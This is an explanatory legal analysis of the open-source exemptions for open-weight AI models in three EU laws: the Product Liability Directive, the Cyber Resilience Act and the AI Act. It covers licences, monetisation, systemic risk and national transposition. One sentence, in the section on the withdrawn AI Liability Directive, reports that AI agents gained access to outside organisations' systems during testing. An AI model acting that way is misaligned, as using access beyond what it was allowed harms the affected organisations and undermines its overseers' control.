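# Open-source exemptions in EU product liability, cybersecurity and AI law, and how they apply to open-weight AI models

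## Open-weight models and what EU law means by open source

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Free and open-source software has openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the software. The two categories overlap only in part, because a company can post a model's weights but keep the training data private, or forbid commercial use in the licence.

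In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act all treat free and open-source software more lightly than other products. Lawmakers wrote the exemptions in the first two with ordinary software in mind, and only the AI Act's exemptions address AI models directly. Each law defines open source differently, so a publisher can qualify for an exemption under one law but not another.

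### The three laws

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective products. Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim for death and personal injury, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of non-professional data. No regulator enforces these rules; victims sue in national courts. Recital 13 confirms that software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. As corrected in May 2026, the Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

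Placing a product on the market means first supplying it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. For software, this raises the question of which supply is the first, since every download makes a new copy. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance on that Act, says that a version is placed on the market once, so later downloads of it are not new placements. The guidance does not bind national courts interpreting the Directive, but if they read the Directive the same way, a model version that a company first supplied commercially before the cut-off stays outside the new regime however many people download it afterwards.

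The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must design these products securely and deal with vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use them. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick describes the guidance as adopted, but *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, on the independent website cyberresilienceact.eu, treats formal adoption as pending until all the language versions are ready.

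The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many systems. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place a model in this class if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, and a model with systemic risk cannot benefit from the open-source exemption. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Their duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 they have been liable to fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover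 or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, changed other parts of the timetable. According to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, the rules for high-risk AI systems now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law did not change the wording of the open-source exemption for general-purpose models.

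### What a model release contains

A developer can publish up to five parts of an AI model. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The architecture is the layout that determines how those numbers combine with an input. Inference code is the program that loads the weights and computes an output. Training code is the program that produced the weights, and the training data is the text, images or other material it used. Open-weight releases commonly include the weights, architecture and inference code but leave out much or all of the training code and data. The AI Act does not define "model" as such, but the French consultancy inno3 infers from the text, in *Open Source and AI*, that a model consists of the architecture, the parameters and the inference code.

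Source code is easier to identify in ordinary software than in an open-weight model. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), which the July text replaced, distinguishes source code, the instructions that people write in a programming language, from machine code, the binary instructions that a processor executes. Model weights are neither, because nobody writes them and the processor does not execute them.

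Training can be compared to compilation, because it turns data and training code into an unreadable file of numbers that resembles machine code. On this view, an open-weight release is like a program given away without its source code. Weights can also be compared to source code, because they are what developers usually edit. To change a model's behaviour, developers seldom go back to the original data. They fine-tune the model, which means training the existing weights a little further. The Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that many model publishers use, defines source as "the preferred form for making modifications", and weights arguably fit that definition.

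Neither the Directive nor the Cyber Resilience Act settles which analogy applies. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code, so on a literal reading, a weights file alone might not be software. The inference code is clearly software, and its source is usually public, which may be enough to bring the whole release within the definition. The Directive has a similar gap. Recital 13 lists AI systems as software but excludes information, and "the mere source code of software", from the notion of a product. Orrick notes that the Commission may address the overlap between the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act in later guidance.

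The AI Act avoids the problem because its test for models does not mention source code. Article 53(2) requires a free and open-source licence and public access to three things: the parameters including the weights, information on the architecture, and information on usage. The Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. A publisher could meet the access requirements with weights and good documentation alone. inno3 mistakenly includes code when it summarises the test as access to "code, parameters and architecture".

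### The definitions compared

Outside the law, the main reference is *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has long maintained the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition carries over four freedoms, which GZERO Media's *What is open source AI anyway* describes as the freedom to use the system without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it for any purpose.

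| Definition | What the publisher must open | What users must be free to do | Training data | Earning money from the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, recital 14 | Source code | Access, use, modify and redistribute | No requirement | Outside the definition, but commercial supply ends the exemption |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(48) | Source code | Access, use, modify and redistribute | No requirement | Outside the definition, but monetisation can make the publisher a manufacturer |
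| AI Act, Article 53(2) and recital 102 | Weights and other parameters, information on architecture and usage | Access, use, modify and redistribute; the licence may require credit and comparable terms | No requirement for the exemption | Monetisation ends the exemption |
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Parameters, and the code for training and running the system | Use, study, modify and share for any purpose | Detailed information about the data, though not the data itself | No condition |

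The three laws use similar wording, but they do not all treat access the same way. Orrick reports that under the Cyber Resilience Act, "openly shared" means publicly available, so code shared only on a restricted or conditional basis does not qualify, even under an open-source licence. The final guidance is somewhat more generous than the draft. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed a clarification that common ways of sharing code upstream (with the project it came from) and downstream (with those who build on it) can qualify. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission lets a publisher verify users before they download a model, if the check is a reasonable safety measure and does not unfairly discriminate. A model behind an identity check might therefore be open under the AI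 Act but not "openly shared" under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Four hypothetical publishers make the differences easier to follow:

- (A) A university posts weights under Apache 2.0.
- (B) A company posts weights under Apache 2.0 and sells hosted access to the same model.
- (C) A company posts weights freely and sells a stronger closed model.
- (D) A company gives out weights only to people who hand over personal data for marketing.

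A and B use the same licence, so any difference in how the law treats them must come from the rules on commercial activity. Whether C counts as open source depends on what "freely" means in its licence. D has a problem regardless of its licence, because it puts a condition on access that is unrelated to safety.

### Which licences qualify under the AI Act

Recital 102 of the AI Act describes a licence under which users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute a model or modified versions of it. The Commission considers that a licence lacking any of these rights does not qualify as open source. Access means that anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. Use means that the provider will not charge for use or rely on intellectual property rights to restrict it. The licence may place limited conditions on redistribution, such as crediting the author.

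A licence may also require people who redistribute the model to keep the same or compatible terms, a condition software developers call copyleft. Without such a clause, recipients should be able to release their own versions under closed terms. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, interprets the guidelines as accepting both kinds of licence.

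The Commission lists four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions that start at a certain number of users;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

It is less clear whether a licence may restrict use on safety grounds, because two paragraphs of the guidelines are in tension. According to paragraph 80, the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. Yet paragraph 84 lets licensors add specific safety terms for applications where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

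The natural way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to read paragraph 84 as a narrow exception to paragraph 80. The wording of paragraph 84 supports this, since the licence must "generally" permit use for any purpose and the safety terms depart from that. If paragraph 80 were absolute, the sentence on safety terms would have no effect. It seems strained to reconcile them instead by reading paragraph 80 as barring only restrictions based on intellectual property and paragraph 84 as allowing restrictions based on contract, because the Commission itself describes open-source licensing as a use of copyright.

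The exception has weak support in the Act, though. Recital 102 mentions crediting the original provider and keeping identical or comparable distribution terms as acceptable conditions, but it does not mention safety. The Commission will base its enforcement on its interpretation in the guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The AI Office will probably accept a carefully drafted safety clause, but the Court might not.

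Existing licences are fairly easy to classify, with one exception. The permissive licences Apache 2.0 and MIT allow use for any purpose, modification and redistribution. Both require redistributors to keep the licence and copyright notices, and Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed. Paragraphs 80 and 82 permit these conditions, so publishers A and B pass the licence test, although they must still publish the information on architecture and usage.

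Meta's Llama 4 Community License of 2025 does not qualify, because a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The Commission looks at the terms of the licence and expressly names thresholds of this sort as disqualifying, so it does not matter that very few companies are that large. If publisher C used such a licence, it would lose the exemption whatever it sold alongside the model. The Mistral AI Research License, under which the French company Mistral has released some of its models, also does not qualify, because it limits use to research.

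A licence like CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, is harder to assess. It permits commercial use and redistribution but lists forbidden uses, and anyone who redistributes the model must pass the list on. A ban on exploiting minors fits paragraph 84 easily. The ban on providing medical advice, which applies even to a hospital that has carefully tested its system, is less obviously proportionate. A licence must grant all four rights to qualify, so the publisher could lose the exemption because of a single overbroad item. Publishers who want a safety clause would do better with a short list in which each item names a serious risk.

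Such clauses may also be hard to enforce. In a forum discussion, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, an Open Source Initiative staff member who had earlier worked for the EU on the AI Act's open-source exemption argued that use policies make sense for a hosted service but are "pretty much unenforceable" once people run the model on their own machines. This is mostly right about detection, since a publisher cannot see what happens on someone else's computer. It is less convincing for companies that build visible products on a model and can be sued over the licence.

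### The dispute over training data

The AI Act is looser than the Open Source AI Definition in two respects. The exemption doesn't require a provider to release training code or information about the data, although a separate duty to publish a summary of the training content applies to open and closed models alike. The Commission also accepts some safety restrictions, whereas the Definition requires that a model be usable for any purpose. The Act is stricter about monetisation. Under recital 103, a provider who charges for a model or otherwise monetises it loses the exemption, whereas the Definition has no rule on how a publisher makes money.

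The Initiative's rule on data was the most contested part of its definition. It requires developers to provide enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to release the dataset. Ayah Bdeir, an adviser at Mozilla who took part in the drafting, defended the rule in Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024), arguing that developers may have no right to distribute the material they trained on and that publishing all of it could expose them to legal risk. In the forum discussion, the Initiative's staff member raised further problems, including privacy and differences between countries in how the same artistic work is licensed.

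Open-source purists, as Tech Brew calls them, lobbied for release of the full training dataset. Without it, outsiders cannot repeat the training or check directly what a model learned from, so their freedom to study the model is incomplete. But requiring the data would limit the open-source label to models whose developers can lawfully republish everything they used, which would exclude most models that train on material from the open web.

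Meta, by contrast, objected that its models are open source, that no single definition of open-source AI exists, and that older definitions do not capture the complexity of current models. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, questioned whether there should be a definition at all and whether the Initiative was the right organisation to write one. None of this changes a publisher's legal position, because the EU laws do not refer to the Initiative's definition.

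Critics call it open-washing when a company labels a model open source but withholds much of what the label implies. This affects what a buyer can infer from the label. In 2024 Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 generative AI systems and found that many of the self-described open-source ones were open-weight at best, with little disclosure about training data. Their survey predates the Open Source Initiative's definition and the Commission's guidelines, so it is a better guide to the market at that time than to the current one. Confusion persisted in October 2025, when Gabriel Toscano of Duke University gave a talk on models labelled open. The Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* still describes openness in AI as "inconsistently understood".

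inno3 argues that the AI Act's minimal definition invites open-washing, and gives Meta's Llama as an example. The example is a poor one, since a user threshold now disqualifies a licence in the Commission's eyes. The argument holds up better on data: a company can keep its dataset and training code secret, publish the weights under Apache 2.0, and meet the Act's definition in full. The label is also becoming more valuable. In June 2026, according to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), the Commission announced an Open Source Strategy that promotes open-source technology in public administrations, which gives companies a commercial reason to claim the name.

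## The Product Liability Directive's exemption for free and open-source software

Article 2(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, excludes free and open-source software if its publisher developed or supplied it "outside the course of a commercial activity". A publisher who relies on the exclusion has to meet three conditions:

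1. What it released is software.
2. The software is free and open source.
3. The publisher developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity.

A victim cannot bring a strict-liability claim against a publisher who meets all three conditions, however defective the software is. But a publisher who fails the open-source condition is not automatically liable, because the Directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service in the course of a commercial activity. A university that releases weights under a research-only licence fails the open-source condition, but is normally outside the Directive anyway. The exemption overlaps with the commercial-activity requirement, since recital 14 describes non-commercial open-source software as "by definition" not placed on the market. The exemption mostly adds the recital's guidance on which open-source releases count as non-commercial.

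Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. Read literally, the "or" would exempt a program that volunteers wrote and a company then sold. Recital 14 rules this out because the Directive applies whenever someone supplies the software for a price, so how the software reaches users matters more than how it was developed. A publisher facing a claim would probably also have to prove that the exemption applies, because Article 11 protects a manufacturer only if it shows that it did not place the product on the market.

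### What counts as commercial

Contributors get the broadest protection under Recital 14. Developing free and open-source software, or contributing to it, does not count as making it available on the market, so a researcher who fixes a bug in a model's inference code does not become liable as a manufacturer. Posting software on an open repository does not count either, unless it is done in the course of a commercial activity. Supply by non-profit organisations is in principle not business-related, with the same exception. Both exceptions are circular, because applying them requires knowing what counts as a commercial activity.

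Under the recital, supply is commercial if the publisher charges a price, or if it asks for personal data and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. For example, a publisher can use personal data in crash reports to fix security flaws without making the supply commercial, but the supply becomes commercial if the publisher also uses them for marketing.

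This wording may also apply to publishers with no interest in marketing. For example, a laboratory might ask for names and affiliations before a download to keep a model away from dangerous users. The Commission accepts such checks under the AI Act, but under the Directive a court could treat the data as payment, because preventing misuse is not obviously the same as improving the security of the software. Users probably do not give data "in exchange" for a model if the publisher only checks the data and makes no further use of it, but the recital does not confirm this.

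Supply can be commercial even if users provide neither money nor data. Article 4(7) covers supply "free of charge" in the course of a commercial activity, and recital 26 gives the examples of products supplied for a sponsoring campaign and products made for a publicly funded service. Companies usually earn money from open models through paid support, hosting, or the sale of a companion product, but the Directive has no guidance on these.

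### Whether weights are a product

The exemption matters only if the Directive would otherwise apply, so a publisher might first argue that a file of weights is not a product. The Directive does not define software. In the reasons for its implementing bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government presents this as leaving room for future technology. In its Lobbyregister entry, *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the internet industry association eco criticises the lack of definitions of "software" and "AI".

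One argument for treating weights as software is that Recital 13 says software can cause damage "through its execution", and weights largely determine what happens when a computer runs a model. The recital also lists AI systems as an example of software. However, the AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, because a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Recital 13 uses the AI Act's term for providers of AI systems and does not mention model providers, but this is weak evidence that models are excluded, since the recital's list of examples is open-ended.

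A second possibility is that weights count only as a component. Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into or connected to a product. Weights inside a medical app or a robot easily fit this definition, whether or not they were a product on their own.

The argument that weights are information relies on recital 13, which excludes the content of digital files, "such as media files or e-books", and mere source code. Weights resemble such content in that no processor executes them. Unlike e-books, however, weights are used only by machines, which weakens the comparison. The Directive also treats one kind of machine-readable data as a product, namely the design files that control 3D printers and similar tools. This could support treating weights as a product too, but it could also support the opposite view, because lawmakers had to mention those files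 expressly to include them.

In a footnote to its March 2026 draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission went further than the recital and stated that "computer code itself" is not a product under the Directive. The draft treats machine code as computer code, so a literal reading would exclude every program from a law that expressly covers software. The footnote therefore makes sense only if it means source code. Even then, it would carry little weight, because the draft also states that the guidance does not apply to other EU laws. It is unclear whether the July text kept the footnote, since the overview of that text on cyberresilienceact.eu covers source code but does not mention product liability.

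The classification has practical consequences:

- If weights are software, a commercial publisher is a manufacturer, and a non-commercial one can rely on Article 2(2).
- If they are only a component, the publisher can be liable only when the weights make someone else's product defective. Article 2(2) would not literally fit, because it covers only software, but a non-commercial publisher could still show that it never placed anything on the market.
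- If they are information, even a publisher who sells bare weights escapes strict liability, while the maker of a finished AI system does not.

Courts will probably treat most releases as software, because publishers usually supply inference code with the weights and neither works without the other. A publisher who uploads only the weights has a better argument that the release is not software, although it would be odd if omitting a short program changed who pays for an injury.

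Separately from the exemption, product liability may not cover inaccurate advice from a model. Under the old directive, the Court of Justice held in *Krone* that a newspaper's inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, concludes in a written opinion for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee (*Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, 2026) that grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot would likewise fall outside product liability, even if it injures someone. He concedes that the Court relied on the line between products and services, and that this reasoning is weaker now that the Directive covers some services. A claimant could also argue that the defect lies in the software that generated the advice. If Wagner is right, the open-source exemption matters less for chatbots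 than for models that steer machines or delete files.

### The four publishers

In case A, the university's Apache 2.0 release is exempt because the university is a non-profit, charges nothing and collects no data. It might not be exempt if the university built the model for a publicly funded service, such as a hospital's triage tool, because recital 26 treats products made for such services as commercial.

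D loses the exemption because it asks for personal data and uses them for marketing, regardless of its licence and even though it charges nothing. If its model is a product, D is strictly liable like any other manufacturer.

B posts weights and sells hosted access to the same model. The paid service is clearly commercial, and recital 13 covers software used through the cloud. It is harder to say whether B is liable when a downloaded copy injures someone. B can argue that the download is not commercial, because recital 14 names only a price and personal data and the download involves neither. If every free release by a company were commercial, the recital's sentence about open repositories would protect hardly anyone except non-profits and hobbyists. A claimant would reply that the free weights advertise the paid service, much like a product supplied in a sponsoring campaign.

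The Cyber Resilience Act could support either side. Its recitals treat an intention to monetise other services as a sign of commercial activity, and Open Source For You reports that the final guidance also lists paid enterprise editions. Parliament and Council adopted both laws on the same day, 23 October 2024, so B could argue that they deliberately left indirect earnings out of the Directive. But the two laws define "making available on the market" in almost the same words, and recital 12 of the Directive says its definitions should match those in general EU product law. The two laws are therefore somewhat more likely to be read the same way, and it would be risky for B to rely on the exemption for its downloads.

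C has a better chance of exemption, provided that its licence is open source, because it sells a different model and people can use the free one without becoming customers. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, whether supply is commercial depends on factors such as its regularity and the supplier's intentions. A company that posts one old model for researchers looks non-commercial. If it releases a small model every few months, with prominent links to the paid version, the free model looks more like a promotional sample for the paid one. If C's licence is not open source, Article 2(2) does not apply, and C can argue only that its supply was not commercial, without relying on the recital.

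### Models released before 9 December 2026

If courts follow the European Commission's approach to the Cyber Resilience Act, downloads after the cut-off do not bring an older commercial release under the new product liability rules. This is because the Commission's draft treats the manufacturer as having made "a virtually infinite number of copies" when it first offered the version. Minor updates keep the original date, and only a substantial modification sets a new one.

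National courts could instead treat each download as a separate product with its own date, since EU product rules normally apply to each individual item. Copies of an old model downloaded after the new rules start to apply would then be covered by them. The Commission's approach is more workable for software because it avoids subjecting a publisher to two liability regimes for identical files. But it could leave a popular model from 2025 under the old regime for as long as people download it.

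All this assumes that the first release was commercial. A university that posted weights non-commercially in 2025 did not place them on the market, so a company that first sells the unchanged model in 2027 places it on the market that year. The same applies to B if its original release was genuinely non-commercial and it starts selling access only after the cut-off. B can hardly argue both that its early downloads were exempt and that they placed the model on the market before the cut-off.

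### Transposition in Germany and Austria

EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The German bill keeps the 1989 Act for products placed on the market before that date. The Bundestag scheduled a vote on the bill for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed it that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

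The government's bill defined "product" to include software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business activity (*Geschäftstätigkeit*). A separate clause exempts the maker of a non-commercial open-source component from liability, but not the company that builds it into a product. The explanatory notes repeat recital 14's points on non-profits, prices and personal data but do not discuss hosting or other indirect earnings, so they do not help B and C.

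Austria is further behind and has no enacted version of the exemption to compare with Germany's. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), consultation on the Austrian draft law ended on 12 November, and the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The delay could hurt victims, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Until the new law is in force, Austrian courts can apply the Directive only by interpreting existing law in line with it, as far as that law's wording allows.

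EU member states may not widen or narrow the exemption, because Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except where the Directive allows them.

### Fault-based claims and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

An exempt developer can still be sued. Article 2(4) preserves claims in contract, and claims in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) that do not rest on a product's defectiveness as such. In Germany, a victim can sue under section 823 of the Civil Code if the developer breached a duty of care and was at fault. A developer could face such a claim if it knew that its model gave dangerous instructions to a medical device and published the model without a warning.

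These claims also cover some losses that the Directive leaves out. Wagner gives the example of a traffic accident caused by a defective product. The owner of a private car can use product liability law, but the owner of a van used only for business has to rely on tort law, a result Wagner calls absurd.

Fault is usually harder to prove than a defect. Under the Directive, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. Someone suing an exempt developer gets neither advantage from the Directive, but national law may help. Since a 1968 judgment about a contaminated poultry vaccine, German courts have generally required a manufacturer to disprove fault once the victim has proved a defect. It is uncertain whether they would require the same of a university that gives away research weights.

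Contract claims are less promising, because open-source licences usually disclaim warranties and limit liability. A bystander has no contract with the developer, so the disclaimer does not bind them, but they have no contractual claim either. A commercial publisher cannot use the disclaimer to avoid strict liability, because Article 15 prevents companies from excluding it by contract.

According to Wagner, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would have made fault-based claims easier by adding rights to evidence, and presumptions of causation linked to them, to national tort law. It would have mattered most to people with no strict-liability claim, including the victims of exempt open-weight models. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Wagner agrees with the withdrawal and considers national tort law the proper place to balance interests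 such as privacy and freedom of information.

The dispute returned in autumn 2026, after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a European Parliament debate on 22 October in which the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the AI Act works through duties and fines, which do not compensate injured people.

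### Should the law shield open-weight developers?

Recital 14 justifies the exemption by the need to protect research and innovation. Under strict liability, a manufacturer normally spreads the cost of accidents across its customers through the price, but a developer who gives a model away can't do this. The potential cost is also larger now, because the new regime removes the cap on a German manufacturer's total liability for personal injury. A university might reasonably stop publishing models if one widely copied defect could lead to claims across Europe.

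The same argument barely supports exempting a large company that gives away a model to attract developers or weaken a competitor, because the company can buy insurance and recover the cost from its other products. Defenders of a broad exemption can reply that outside researchers benefit from the weights whatever the company's motive, and that a court cannot easily tell whether the release was strategic or generous. This is a fair objection to a test of motive, but a court can instead look at how the company earns money.

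Developers also lose control of the weights once people have downloaded them. They cannot recall the copies, force anyone to install an update or see how people use the model. But they chose the training data, decided how much to test and knew they could not reverse the release. The Directive also has protections for loss of control that are narrower than the open-source exemption. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, unless the cause was still within its control. Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially also becomes a manufacturer.

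Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Wagner knows of no case in forty years in which a manufacturer successfully used the German version, partly because the courts already judge a product by the safety standards at the time of its release. A complete exemption is therefore considerably safer for a non-commercial developer than this defence.

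The case for shielding developers is more convincing when a company builds the model into a product, because that company knows the intended use, can test for it and remains liable to the victim. But it may be unable to find a flaw that originated in training. The German government argues that manufacturers in general should be liable because they are usually best placed to avoid defects, but the original developer is often best placed to avoid flaws in the weights.

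Sometimes there is no such company, as when a person runs downloaded weights at home and suffers harm, or a criminal uses an open model against a stranger. If the developer is exempt, the victim may have only a claim against someone they cannot identify or a difficult fault-based claim against the developer. People who run raw weights themselves arguably accept some of the risk, but this does not apply to the stranger. Article 8(5) allows but does not require countries to compensate victims through public or industry schemes when nobody is liable under the Directive.

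Together, these arguments support a firm exemption for universities and volunteers and a much narrower one for companies that profit from a release. The Directive broadly follows that division but gives courts little guidance on companies like B and C, which profit indirectly.

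## What publishers of open models still owe under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

An open-weight publisher that avoids strict liability can still have regulatory duties, even if its model never harms anyone. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both reduce these duties for open source. The reduction under the AI Act depends mostly on how capable the model is and whether the publisher earns money from it, while under the Cyber Resilience Act it depends on whether the publisher places software on the market.

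### The AI Act's three exemptions

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act. The exemption does not apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. Article 50 covers chatbots and systems that generate text, images, audio or video, so most finished products built on a generative model are not exempt. The exemption makes little difference to the remaining systems, because the Act imposes hardly any duties on them anyway. Bare weights are a model rather than a system, so their publisher cannot rely on Article 2(12).

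Article 25(4) requires companies that supply parts for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. It therefore helps the maintainers of an inference library or the publisher of a narrow model, such as the European Commission's example of a model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. Read literally, Article 25(4) would oblige the publisher of an open-weight general-purpose model to sign an agreement with every high-risk provider that uses it. It is hard to see how a publisher could do this without knowing who has downloaded the weights, and a court might hold that an anonymous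 download is not "supply" under this article.

The exemption for general-purpose models in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) is the one that matters for most open-weight publishers. The amending law of July 2026 did not change its wording but postponed the high-risk rules. An open-source system that loses the Article 2(12) exemption because it is high-risk will therefore be little affected before December 2027.

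### What the model exemption removes

A publisher who meets the licence and access conditions does not have to:

- write technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results for the AI Office and national authorities;
- prepare documentation for companies that want to build the model into their systems;
- appoint an authorised representative in the EU, a duty that otherwise applies to providers based elsewhere.

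The publisher of an open model still has two duties under the AI Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and it must publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission explains that the Act keeps these duties while waiving others because outsiders can learn a good deal about a model from its weights and documentation, but not what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

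The exemption saves publishers less than the list suggests. To qualify, they must release information on the model's architecture, capabilities, limitations and integration, which covers part of what the documentation for other companies would contain. The Commission can also still request information, evaluate the model and order corrective measures. For a publisher outside the EU, the most useful part of the exemption may be not having to find and pay a representative.

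### Why systemic risk cancels the exemption

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. It is based on the transparency of open releases, but transparency does not make a dangerous capability less dangerous, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Providers of these models therefore owe the three duties above, and must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Protection against theft makes little sense once the weights are public, but it still matters in the months before release.

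The timing of compliance matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Recital 112 of the AI Act describes early notification as especially valuable for models that the developer plans to release openly, since compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

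A provider can rebut the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission does not treat this level as fixed, so as the most advanced models improve, the publisher of a large open model that is well behind them has a better argument that its model no longer belongs in the class, and can use benchmark scores to support it. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safety measures do not rebut the presumption, since the Commission counts them as ways of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

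### The monetisation test

Even a model without systemic risk loses the exemption if its provider monetises it. The Commission's guidelines, in paragraphs 85 to 89, treat four arrangements as monetisation:

- academic users get the model free, but commercial or large-scale users pay;
- the provider charges for support or other services without which the model would not work or be accessible;
- users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access;
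- the provider hosts the model only on its own site, where users pay or see paid advertising.

A provider may sell support, plug-ins, update systems or a premium version with advanced features without losing the open-source exemption, as long as people can still take and use the open model without buying anything.

This favours B, which sells hosted access to weights that anyone can download. Its customers pay for convenience and can run the model elsewhere. B's position would be different if it sold hosted access for six months before posting the weights, because the model would be available only on a paid platform during that time. C's stronger closed model has no exemption. It looks like either a premium version of the free model or a separate product, and either way the free model keeps its exemption if its licence qualifies.

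B should still be careful, because the guidelines are more generous than the Act's recital. Recital 103 denies the exemption to components monetised "through the provision of technical support or other services", including through a software platform, and makes no exception for optional services. A court that read those words literally could decide that B monetises its model. The Commission's reading is better, since a company that can never earn anything from services around an open model has little reason to publish one. The AI Office will apply that reading, but it does not bind the Court of Justice.

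The guidelines are stricter on personal data than Recital 103. The recital allows the use of personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, while the Commission accepts only processing that is strictly limited to the security of the model and brings no commercial or financial gain. D wants the data for marketing, so it meets neither test. A laboratory that checks identities before a download should pass, because the Commission separately accepts user verification as a safety measure, but it would be wise not to use the list of names for anything else.

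A microenterprise can also charge another microenterprise for a model without losing the exemption. EU law defines a microenterprise as a firm with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million. The guidelines do not explain whether the firm keeps the exemption if it also sells the same model to a large company.

### When open-source software is on the market under the Cyber Resilience Act

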